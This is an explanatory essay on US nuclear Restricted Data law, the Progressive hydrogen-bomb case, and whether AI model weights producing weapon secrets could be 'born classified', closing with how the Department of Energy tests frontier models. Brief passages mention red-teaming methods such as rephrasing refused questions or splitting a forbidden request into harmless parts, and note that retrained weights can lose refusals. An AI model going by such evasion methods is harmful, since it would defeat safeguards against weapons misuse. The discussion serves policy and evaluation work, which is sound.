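# Nuclear Restricted Data and Whether AI Model Weights Could Be Classified

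## What Restricted Data is and how it differs from other secrets

Restricted Data is the US legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. Congress created it in 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the Department of Energy now administers. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but on the usual reading of the Act, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Lawyers have begun to ask whether that rule extends to artificial intelligence models.

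Suppose a company trains a language model on text from the public internet. None of its staff hold security clearances, and the training data included no classified documents. Before release, the company lets government experts question the model, and they find that it can state a fact about weapon design that the Department of Energy keeps secret. The experts know how to treat that answer. But the company also holds the model's weights, a very large file of numbers used to generate the answer, and it may be planning to publish them. Whether the weights are themselves a nuclear secret depends first on what Restricted Data covers.

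### The statutory definition

Section 11(y) of the Act, codified at 42 U.S.C. 2014(y), defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects, except data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category under section 142.

The phrase "all data" is unqualified, so it applies regardless of who produced the data, whether they came from a laboratory or a library, or how much harm their release would do. Congress did not define "data", and directed only that its intent be construed from the words used in the definitions. The Department of Energy has filled part of the gap in its own rules. The *Introduction* to those rules in the Code of Federal Regulations defines "information" as facts, data or knowledge, as distinct from the medium that holds them. The medium is "matter", which includes electronic files, and "classified matter" is anything that "contains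 or reveals classified information". Under these definitions, the weapon fact in the company's case is information, and the weights, if the law covers them, would most naturally be matter.

The word "concerning" is broad, and the Act's other definitions extend its reach. The "design" of a weapon includes drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research and development data relevant to that information. "Research and development" includes "theoretical analysis, exploration, or experimentation". A calculation on paper can therefore be design data even if nobody has built or tested anything, and the wording could also cover a calculation done by a machine.

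The first of the three subjects is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". An atomic weapon is a device that uses energy from fission or other nuclear transformation and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device, so the term includes hydrogen bombs. It does not include a missile or aircraft that carries the device, if the carrier is a separable part.

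The next subject is "the production of special nuclear material", which chiefly means plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. Production includes separating the material from other substances, so it covers uranium enrichment. The last subject is the use of special nuclear material "in the production of energy". Taken literally, that includes the workings of an ordinary nuclear power station.

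The definition would cover civil nuclear engineering if it did not exclude data that the government has officially removed from the category. Congress wrote no exception for facts already in print, which matters a good deal for a model trained on public text.

### Why the wording is read as classification at birth

The "born classified" reading follows from these provisions. Everything within the three subjects is Restricted Data unless officials have removed it under section 142. They cannot remove something that does not yet exist, so a new fact within the subjects is Restricted Data from the start and remains so until they remove it. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, no positive action is needed to put information into the category, and the government's only power is to remove it.

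This is an inference, though a strong one. Quist points out that the Act never calls Restricted Data "classified" but implies that it is by providing for its declassification. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Physics World, is more guarded, saying that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret.

Under this reading, a private person could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it for lack of a clearance, as Quist observes. The company in the example is in much the same position. The Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, but it does prohibit communicating the data to unauthorised people, on threat of criminal penalties and court injunctions.

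The Department of Energy's current rules are milder than the pure doctrine. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (the abbreviations are for Restricted Data and two offshoots described below), new information becomes Restricted Data only if it meets two conditions. It must fall within the three subjects, and its unauthorised release must reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director of the department's Office of Classification makes this "initial determination". Among other things, the director must weigh

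- whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would make the system look foolish;
- whether it would significantly help an adversary, or would help terrorists, towards a weapon;
- whether publication would benefit public discussion, education or economic growth.

If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director may not classify.

The director also starts from two lists of presumptions. Detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are presumed to be Restricted Data, as are the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. Basic science, including mathematics and theoretical physics, is presumed unclassified, as are civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how production processes work. A model's explanation of fission to a student would clearly fall under the second list. An official may argue against these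 presumptions in a particular case.

Quist doubts that the department has the authority to do all this. Writing about an earlier version of the rules, issued in the late 1990s, he argued that officials can decide whether information fits the definition, but that the Act may not let them keep information that fits out of the category merely because the need for secrecy is doubtful. The Act's text supports him, because although Section 142 is headed "Classification and declassification of Restricted Data", its provisions are almost entirely about removing information from the category. But a system in which every fact about reactors was secret until an official released it would be unworkable, and the department has used the less strict version for more than two decades.

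The two versions start the same way for the company, because under the department's rules, new information within the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director decides. The model's answer is also unlikely to be new. The testers would usually recognise it because it matches a fact that the department already protects, so only its appearance in a model's output would be new. However, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that private people generated without a government contract, and must do so in writing. That decision would seem unnecessary if information were Restricted Data from the moment it was created.

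### How Congress arrived at this wording

Secrecy about fission began with the scientists. Quist recounts that from 1940, without any government order, American physicists withheld their own papers, including a report that graphite would work well in a reactor. The Army then ran the wartime bomb project under rules that gave each worker only the information needed for the job.

After the war, Congress initially meant to be more liberal. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 separated "basic scientific information", which would be free, from "related technical information", which the government would control. Legislators found the line hard to draw. While they were working on the bill in early 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada, and many already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. Restricted data entered the bill in committee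 that April, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. The bill became law on 1 August 1946. Instead of separating science from technology, it put nearly everything in a single category, from which the new Atomic Energy Commission could remove data it found publishable "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

By 1954 Congress wanted a civil nuclear industry, and President Eisenhower wanted to share reactor technology with friendly countries. But the revised Act barely changed the definition of Restricted Data. Congress added the word "design" to the 1946 definition and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy". It made a bigger change to the test for releasing information. The Commission could now release whatever could be published "without undue risk", which allows for some harm,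 while the older wording on its face allowed none, and it released much information as a result. Congress later abolished the Commission and transferred its powers over Restricted Data to the Department of Energy, although the statute still refers to "the Commission".

### Ordinary national security information

Nearly all other classified information in the United States is "national security information", which is classified under a presidential order. The order in force is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises classification, issued new guidance under it as recently as August 2026, as described in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

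Information enters this system only when an official with the necessary authority determines that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also concern one of the subjects listed in the order and, according to the summary in The IT Law Wiki, be owned by, produced by or under the control of the federal government. Information can be Restricted Data without any of these links to the government.

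That condition normally excludes a private developer's weights from the order. If a company trains a model at its own expense, on its own or rented computers, the government neither owns nor controls the weights, however dangerous the model may be. That would change if the company had trained the model for an agency under contract. The testers' written report is a government product, so officials could classify it under the order even if the order did not cover the model it describes.

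National security information can be declassified automatically on a set date or after a set event, but Restricted Data "is never automatically declassified due to its sensitivity", according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). An interagency panel gives the final ruling on appeals over national security information, but the department's rules require any Restricted Data to be removed from a document before the panel sees it.

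### Declassification and the related categories

Section 142, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* subchapter, governs how data leave the category. It requires the department to determine "from time to time" which data it can publish without undue risk, declassify them, and keep the rest under continuous review. When the data relate primarily to the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree, and the President settles any disagreement. Members of the public may propose declassifications in writing. However, declassifying a subject does not declassify everything that people later discover in it. Quist notes that the rules of the 1990s allowed officials to classify new information in an already declassified subject if it had not spread widely. That rule could apply to a model that went beyond the published record in such a subject.

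Some information leaves Restricted Data without becoming public. Formerly Restricted Data is information that the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly removed from the category because it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and can be adequately protected in the same way as national security information. Despite its name, it is still classified, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* notes. A parallel category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI), covers information about other countries' nuclear programmes that intelligence agencies need to handle. Information moved into either category could not originally be returned to Restricted Data. Energy Secretary Steven Chu complained in 2011 that some sensitive design information had too little protection as a result, and in 2013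 Congress allowed such information to be returned, as the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* record.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is a lower tier that covers sensitive but unclassified information, mainly about the design and security of nuclear defence facilities. The Department of Energy may restrict its spread under section 148, which Congress added in 1981.

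### What model weights are

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program cuts the user's text into pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The last layer gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The program picks one, attaches it to the text and starts again. If θ stands for all the weights together, the model computes

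p(next piece | text so far; θ).

Training sets the weights, θ. They begin as random numbers, so the model at first produces gibberish. The training program has the model predict the next piece of a real document, checks the prediction against what came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right piece more probable. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Training changes only the weights, so whatever the model has learned about chemistry or French grammar is in them. Somebody who opened the file would see only numbers, with no fact written out in readable form.

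Copying the file therefore copies the whole capability. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Anyone with the copy, the program and enough computing hardware can run the same model without paying to train it and without the developer knowing. Unlike a stolen blueprint, which gives the thief only what is drawn on it, copied weights can be used to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. The copy does not include the systems around the model, such as search tools and the filters that check its answers, and a new holder can retrain the weights to weaken any refusals the developer trained into them.

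Developers offer models in two ways. With closed access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send text and receive text back, and the developer can filter the answers, block a user or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot then filter what a user does with a copy or recall the copies.

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University analysis of the Atomic Energy Act, think this difference may matter legally. In their view, weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve, but if the developer can stop the model from communicating that information, perhaps only the outputs are born secret. Section 11(y) does not mention access, so if the distinction holds, it has to come from the word "reveals" in the department's definition of classified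 matter or from the Act's separate prohibitions on communicating Restricted Data.

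## How the government has treated nuclear weapons information produced by private people

The Act's wording leaves the status of the company's weights in doubt, so the company's lawyers and the Department of Energy would both look to earlier cases in which private people produced nuclear information. The earliest known case dates from March 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked the magazine Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. According to Quist, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for the deleted material, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. The Commission did not have to go to court. In 1979 another magazine refused a similar request, and Bethe gave evidence for the government.

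### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland was a writer and campaigner who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. In a talk at a law school symposium, Morland (2005) explained why he had set out to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He thought a clear picture of the weapon would help disarmament, expected publication to do no harm, and believed the First Amendment would protect him. He also wanted a test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

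Morland began in January 1978 by asking a university physics seminar whether anyone knew the secret, and a student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government makes bomb components, suggested an answer. Morland looked up the bomb in two popular encyclopaedias and found that their drawings differed. He interviewed five prominent experts but says that none of them both knew the secret and was willing to help. One of them, George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had challenged his graduate students for years to work it out, but none had succeeded. The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, gave Morland $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified guided tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components.

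Morland got the idea he was missing in November 1978 at Los Alamos, while interviewing a veteran of the wartime bomb project. He asked the man to add some detail to one of the encyclopaedia drawings. The man made a brief remark about it, and Morland guessed the rest. By December he had a drawing he thought fit to publish. At least one useful hint had therefore come from someone who had worked inside the weapons programme rather than from print, but the government did not argue that Morland had seen classified information or that anyone had stolen documents for him.

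The magazine brought the article to the government's attention. Its managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the drawings to Rathjens, who passed them to Washington. On 27 February 1979, the Department of Energy received the article, with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. Judge Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) describe what followed. Two senior officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. On 1 March, the department's general counsel telephoned the editors to say that publication would injure the United States. The next day, an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met them and offered to help rewrite the secret portions so the article could be published. The magazine declined on 7 March, and the government sued the next day. On 9 March, Warren temporarily barred publication.

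The government relied on two sections of the Act. One forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation. The other lets the government ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. In *'Born Classified'*, a column published that month, the press lawyer James Goodale (1979) called the theory unique because the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or that it had leaked. It only had to show that the article met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the required knowledge. In its brief, the government argued that even Morland's original work would be secret Restricted Data, and that Congress wanted such information protected before officials had a chance to assess it.

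The defendants replied that any diligent person could find what was in the article, and that other countries already had it or could get it. They also argued that the Act was unconstitutional because it covered information regardless of its origin or availability and gave citizens no fair notice of what it forbade.

Scientists swore affidavits for both sides. Bethe said that the article described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and that he did not believe these ideas were in the public literature or known to scientists outside the government's weapons programmes. In the extracts printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert says that everything in the article follows from well-known physical principles. Another extract contains the reply that studying such material "does not compel" a reader to derive all the essential principles.

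Warren sided with the government. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by sparing it false starts, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. To show how much one idea can matter, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who left a simple point out of their equation for the chain reaction, an omission that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, by his count some 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as evidence that the information was harder to obtain than the defendants claimed.

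He then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. This reasoning gives great weight to a very unlikely outcome, and a judge could use it to restrain almost any publication that might make nuclear war slightly more likely. Warren also found no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

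The judge found that the defendants had reason to believe publication would injure the country, without looking closely at what they actually thought. Zhang and Henderson conclude that he more or less assumed this knowledge once the government had shown the information to be harmful. They suggest that a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that has publicly warned of nuclear risks from its own models. The facts of 1979 allow a narrower explanation, since two officials had told the editors directly, before the suit, what harm they expected. A developer that had received a similar warning from the department would be in much the same position as the editors, whatever it had said in public before.

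Before ruling, Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators, with two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which filed a brief in the case, had urged an out-of-court solution and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not agree to mediation, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial.

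Morland and the editors refused to apply for security clearances, so they could not read the secret filings in their own case, though their lawyers could. Morland did not learn until September which of his ideas the two sides had been arguing about. By then other people were making the secret public. In May a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a weapons laboratory report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and sent copies to newspapers. In August Chuck Hansen, a private researcher, circulated an open letter to Senator Charles Percy with an account of how the bomb worked. Morland thought the letter contained several obvious errors.

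The government went to court again to stop a student newspaper publisher in Berkeley, California, from printing the Hansen material, but another newspaper printed it in September 1979. The government then declared the Progressive case moot, and no appeals court ruled on the injunction. Morland's article appeared unaltered in the November issue. A month later the magazine printed a full page of his corrections, because some of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong. Morland had found some of the errors by studying the released court papers.

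### Whether assembling public facts can create a secret

The government claimed in 1979 that Morland's article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also claimed that officials may classify information that began in the public domain if somebody has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it and publishing the result would do immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Under this second, bolder claim, which would matter more for a language model, an article could be secret even if every fact in it was available in a library.

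The argument has some force because bomb designers, like other engineers, lose time on ideas that don't work. The public record in 1979 contained several possible designs, and a reader could not easily tell which was right. Someone who picked out the correct parts and showed how they fitted together would save a foreign weapons programme a good deal of effort, even if every part was already in print.

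Warren relied mainly on the narrower claim. He found that the article contained "concepts that are not found in the public realm" and that no published source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He added that even if some of the information was public, the court had to consider the author's skill in recognising what was relevant and asking the right questions. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

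In its report on the episode, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations interpreted Warren as having based his decision on the compilation of information rather than on the individual pieces. That overstates what he decided. He thought some of the pieces were themselves secret, so he never reached the question of whether the compilation would be enough if none of them were.

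Other courts had reached different conclusions. The magazine cited *United States v. Heine*, a wartime case about a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled them from magazines, newspapers, trade catalogues, conversations with factory employees and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. The reports were useful because he had condensed and arranged the material. The appeal court still overturned his espionage conviction, because anyone willing to make the effort could lawfully have found the same information.

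The government relied on later cases about the release of official records. In *Lesar v. United States Department of Justice*, a researcher on the assassination of Martin Luther King argued that many of the names the government had deleted from its files were already public, because he could work them out. The judge held that an expert's ability to piece together an identity does not put it in the public domain. But the researcher was asking the government to hand over its own documents. Forbidding him to publish what he had worked out for himself would have been a much bigger step, and closer to what the government wanted in Morland's case.

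After reviewing these decisions, the House committee concluded that official publication usually makes information public, but that other publication does not unless knowledge of the subject is so widespread that classifying it would be pointless. It added that a court need not treat public knowledge of the parts as public knowledge of the whole.

Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer who testified to the committee, objected that the rule could not work because material that has become public cannot be "rebottled as a secret". The defendants' complaint about fair notice is harder to answer, because a writer can check whether a fact is in print but not whether the government regards a particular combination of printed facts as secret. The list of such combinations would itself be secret. The government also stretched its argument as the case went on. When the laboratory report was found on the library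 shelf, the government's lawyers said that a reader would need Morland's article as a guide to understand it, and Warren left the injunction in place.

The argument seems to fit a language model trained on public text especially well. Warren credited Morland with the skill to tell relevant information from irrelevant and make educated guesses, and a capable model can do some of this for a user who lacks that skill. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" that a court would find a violation of the Act even if a model drew its answer entirely from public sources. That estimate is too confident for an answer found in any physics textbook. It is more plausible when the model has put together something that no publication contains and government experts can confirm that it is right.

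### What outsiders could work out from open sources

In 1976, three years before the Progressive case, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper using public information. He described himself as a below-average physics student and wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Nobody built or tested the design, so it was never shown to work.

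Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute under the Act, but "classified" may not mean that officials made a formal decision. Quist lists the controversies over privately generated Restricted Data from 1950 to 2001 and does not mention Phillips. Two directors of the department's classification office also did not mention him when a journalist later asked them for earlier examples. If information is born classified, the paper could be Restricted Data without an official order. Officials may have only told Phillips or the university that it fell within the definition. The case is therefore good evidence that officials extended the doctrine to a student's work, but weak evidence of a formal decision that a lawyer could cite.

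The government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had already run a more systematic test in the mid-1960s. It asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a credible nuclear weapon from published sources. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily another country could join the nuclear powers. After about three years, it judged that the physicists had succeeded. Their success is evidence of what capable people can infer from open literature, but it is little evidence of what an untrained person could do, because they were trained physicists who worked full time and could submit proposed experiments to the laboratory and receive calculated results. The experiment is also not a precedent for controlling private work, because the physicists worked for the government, which was entitled to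 classify what they wrote.

Both examples weaken the claim that secrecy alone keeps other countries from designing a weapon. They also suggest that a model could arrive at protected information without any leak in its training data. If a developer cited these examples, an official would probably draw the opposite lesson, that a model that did in an afternoon what took a few physicists three years would remove a real obstacle.

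### Private enrichment and fusion companies

Morland and Hansen wanted a confrontation with the government. According to an FAS review, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy groups them with the researcher Bill Arkin as "anti-secrecy" activists who defied or got around the controls. Companies that develop technology for sale have usually behaved differently, and their cases are more like an AI developer's.

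The first of these companies worked on the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. By 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission was worried that centrifuges would let other countries enrich uranium in secret. One of its studies, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), found that a hidden highly enriched uranium plant would be "not too difficult" to build. The Eisenhower administration sought an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep new centrifuge research secret. According to the Archive, John McCone, the Commission's chairman, knew this might not work but thought it "worth trying".

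Four American companies interested in the same technology obtained access permits, under which the Commission let private firms see Restricted Data relevant to civil uses of atomic energy. They then carried out private centrifuge research. Quist writes that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked all four to stop, and they did. Officials were thus prepared to end a line of commercial research altogether, which goes further than asking a magazine to delete some sentences. But the companies had accepted the Commission's terms in return for secret information. An AI developer with no access to classified material has not accepted such terms, although one that also holds classified contracts might have done so for part of its work.

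The next case concerned laser fusion, in which lasers heat a small pellet of hydrogen fuel to try to produce energy. Some of the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb. Quist writes that in the late 1960s and early 1970s questions arose over Restricted Data generated by a private company, which he does not name, that was working on controlled fusion. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the department's classification office, told Secrecy News, an FAS newsletter, that as he recalled, officials in the early 1970s had considered some of KMS Fusion's laser fusion technology to be classified. He also said that a widely available account of the affair was "inaccurate in many ways". His recollection supports the claim that the government had classified private inventions before, but a judge would want documents to confirm it.

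Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the same office, recalled another case, involving a private method for separating isotopes with lasers. He said officials had "a long history" of approaching people in the private sector about work that needed a classification review. Secrecy News published these recollections to correct its earlier statement that there had been only one such case. The error suggests that little of this history is on the public record.

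Weston-Dawkes pointed to a 1972 Atomic Energy Commission notice that instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to notify the Commission once a process had been demonstrated, so that the Commission could give guidance on classification and reporting. Quist, describing the policy behind the notice, remarks that this kind of information is not born classified but becomes classified at "adolescence". Except for the two established methods, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, researchers could work on enrichment without classification until their method showed a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of nuclear material.

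Applied strictly, the doctrine would make an early and unpromising idea for enriching uranium as secret as a working plant. Under that exception, the Commission instead left researchers free until their work reached a threshold of demonstrated capability. An AI developer could argue for a similar threshold, under which its model would raise no question of secrecy until tests showed that it could produce useful weapons information. However, the Commission adopted the policy for a research field in which it could see a practical threshold, and neither notice dealt with general-purpose technology.

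The best-documented industrial case followed this pattern. In 1992 the Australian company Silex Systems began developing SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a laser process for enriching uranium. In 1996 USEC, an American uranium enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. On 26 June 2001 the Department of Energy announced in the Federal Register (2001) that the Secretary had classified "certain elements of the SILEX process" as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice does not identify the elements or give reasons for the decision.

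Nine years passed between the start of the SILEX work and the decision. On a strict reading of the Act, the secret parts were Restricted Data all along. But the notice is worded as a "decision to classify", and the department's policy on isotope separation makes most sense if early research was unclassified. A developer's lawyers could cite SILEX to argue that, in practice, private people are free to work until an official acts. The government could answer that nobody in the case disputed when the information became secret.

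According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), a Department of Energy official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the classification. The newsletter reported that the government had not used the Atomic Energy Act in this way for over twenty years, and that this was the first public notice under the late-1990s rule on privately generated information.

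The owners had good reasons to cooperate, since they would need federal permission anyway to build the enrichment plant they wanted, and secrecy also kept the process from competitors. Classification did not end the project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later granted General Electric-Hitachi a licence to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, using the process, over objections from arms control groups including FAS itself. A developer that offers only closed access to its model could perhaps accept a similar arrangement, but classification would prevent a developer from publishing its weights.

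Secrecy News also distinguished SILEX from the Progressive case. In 1979 the government was protecting information that its own scientists had produced and classified long before Morland rediscovered it, whereas Silex Systems had invented something new. An AI model that output a known weapon secret would present a case like Morland's, while one that devised a new enrichment method would present a case like SILEX, and officials would first have to find out whether the method worked.

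### The "no comment" policy

Day's letter to the department in February 1979 put its officials in an awkward position. Under the department's "no comment" policy, people with access to classified information do not confirm or deny the accuracy or classification of nuclear information that appears in public.

An official's reaction can be more informative than the publication itself. A reader of an article on bomb design does not know whether to believe it. If a weapons scientist says that the third paragraph is classified, the reader learns that it is probably right. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Knopf v. Colby*, a 1975 case over a book about the Central Intelligence Agency. The court thought that readers discount rumours and unnamed sources but would believe an official in a position to know.

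The government set the policy aside in the Progressive case. To obtain the injunction, it had to show that Morland's article was accurate enough to be dangerous. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, affirmed that the article correctly described the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon. The House committee later asked why the government had abandoned its policy and "authenticate[d]" the work by trying to suppress it. It also asked whether officials had wrongly disclosed classified information by releasing affidavits such as Brown's.

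If officials sue to stop a publication containing nuclear information, they show foreign governments which publication to study, but if they ignore it, it spreads. Representative Paul McCloskey, who testified at the committee's hearings, thought the department could not review private work in advance and still do its basic job.

The policy would also create problems for an AI company. Staff without clearances cannot tell whether a model's description of a weapon is accurate, secret or nonsense, and an official following the policy will not tell them. The company could not safely assume that material already on a website is unrestricted, because unofficial publication does not change its legal status. But if the department asked the company to remove a particular answer, the request would reveal to uncleared people that the answer mattered.

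### How far the courts have tested the claim

Quist says the Progressive case is the only one in which the government sued a private party who refused to comply. He seems to have overlooked the suit against the Berkeley publisher, which is in the House committee's record. Both suits ended without a final judgment because publication elsewhere had made them pointless. In the other known disputes over publication or research, the magazine or company did what the government asked. As late as 2001, Secrecy News wrote that no court had tested whether these controls on private information were constitutional.

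In a June 1980 letter to the committee, the Department of Energy called the Act an effective legal mechanism and advised Congress against any major overhaul. It pointed out that courts had enforced the Act in both suits, and it blamed "unfortunate factual developments" for the information coming out anyway. The department also considered the born classified concept as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war.

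McCloskey was not persuaded. He said that the law had failed to suppress the information and that nobody had been shown to have broken it. At the hearing he asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether "the threat of use of the law rather than the law itself" was the department's key weapon. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases". When McCloskey suggested that the department was delaying a test of the law to keep scientists quiet, Fygi said this might be a consequence but was not a deliberate policy.

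A threat of this kind works best on people who could lose something by fighting it, such as a licence, a government contract or a good relationship with the regulator. That was true of most of the industrial cases and would be true of many AI companies. Such a threat works less well on someone who wants a test case, as Morland did, or who can publish before officials find out. A developer that refused to withhold its weights would be the first technology company in this record to make the government defend its claim in court.

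## How the Department of Energy tests frontier models for nuclear weapons knowledge

In 1979, officials read Morland's article and decided within days that part of it was Restricted Data. Nobody can read a file of model weights that way, so to find out whether a model can produce protected information, someone has to question it and recognise a correct answer. For the most important questions, only people with access to nuclear secrets can do this. Within the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile, does most of this work. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

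### Why a developer cannot run the whole test

Developers test their models for many dangers without government help. To test whether a model can carry out a cyber attack, for example, a company's engineers can give it a practice network and see whether it breaks in. They know what success looks like, can discuss it freely, and can publish the score.

In a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, the questions, the correct answers and the results can all be Restricted Data. If a tester asks for the value of a particular quantity in a weapon, the question reveals that designers care about that quantity. The answer key is a list of secrets, and marking a model's answer as correct confirms it, which officials try to avoid under the "no comment" policy. A developer's uncleared staff therefore cannot write the hardest questions or mark the answers, and officials often cannot tell them how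 the model did.

The more detailed a test result is, the more it reveals. An overall score means little to someone who has not seen the questions, while a marked transcript would be nearly as sensitive as a design document. A breakdown by topic falls in between, because it could show a foreign weapons programme which parts of its work the model can help with. The developer would also need that breakdown to fix the problem.

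A company can still test what its model knows from public sources. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote in the system card for o1, the safety report published with the model, that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests. OpenAI acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some steps of weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement. Such tests work reasonably well as a first screen, since a model that fails on textbook nuclear engineering is unlikely to answer more advanced weapons questions. But they don't show whether a model that passes can produce protected facts.

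If a developer tested further on its own and uncleared staff got the model to produce an accurate weapon detail, the company would, on the usual reading of the Act, have Restricted Data in its test logs.

### The 2024 mandate

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce outputs that pose nuclear threats. In the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, the White House (2024) made the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Department of Commerce, the main government contact for AI developers. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons and other risks. The memorandum expressly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's role and gave the Department of Energy the lead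 on it.

The department had 120 days to seek to develop a way of testing models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The work would go mainly to NNSA, which would need

- facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats;
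- automated tests, updated regularly;
- an interface for red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model produce harmful output;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely.

Automated tests and red-teaming find different things. NNSA can ask every model the same automated questions and compare the scores. In red-teaming, a human expert can follow up on a half-right answer, rephrase a question the model has refused, or split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, as a determined user would.

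Once a developer had made a model available at an appropriate classification level, the department was to complete its initial evaluation within 30 days. It was to test the model without significant changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. However, a result from a fine-tuned copy is weaker evidence about the developer's own weights, especially if the testers trained the copy on classified material, because any secret in its answers might have come from that material.

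The department also had to report to the President at least once a year, summarising its findings on each model, judging whether the testing methods were good enough and recommending any corrective action. This included action needed to "safeguard and prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act. The White House thus foresaw in 2024 that a test might turn up something the Act protects. It did not specify whether that would be the model's answers, the test records or the weights, and a lawyer could read the passage as covering any of them.

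None of this required developers to take part, and the 30-day period would not begin unless a company handed over its model. In practice, NNSA could download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's cooperation, but by then everyone the agency was worried about could download it too.

The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the same week, described NNSA as leading nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government. For chemical and biological threats, the department would help coordinate the government's assessments and provide expertise and facilities for classified tests. The department also said that an agreement with the Department of Commerce allowed DOE's national laboratories to lend their expertise to the AI Safety Institute.

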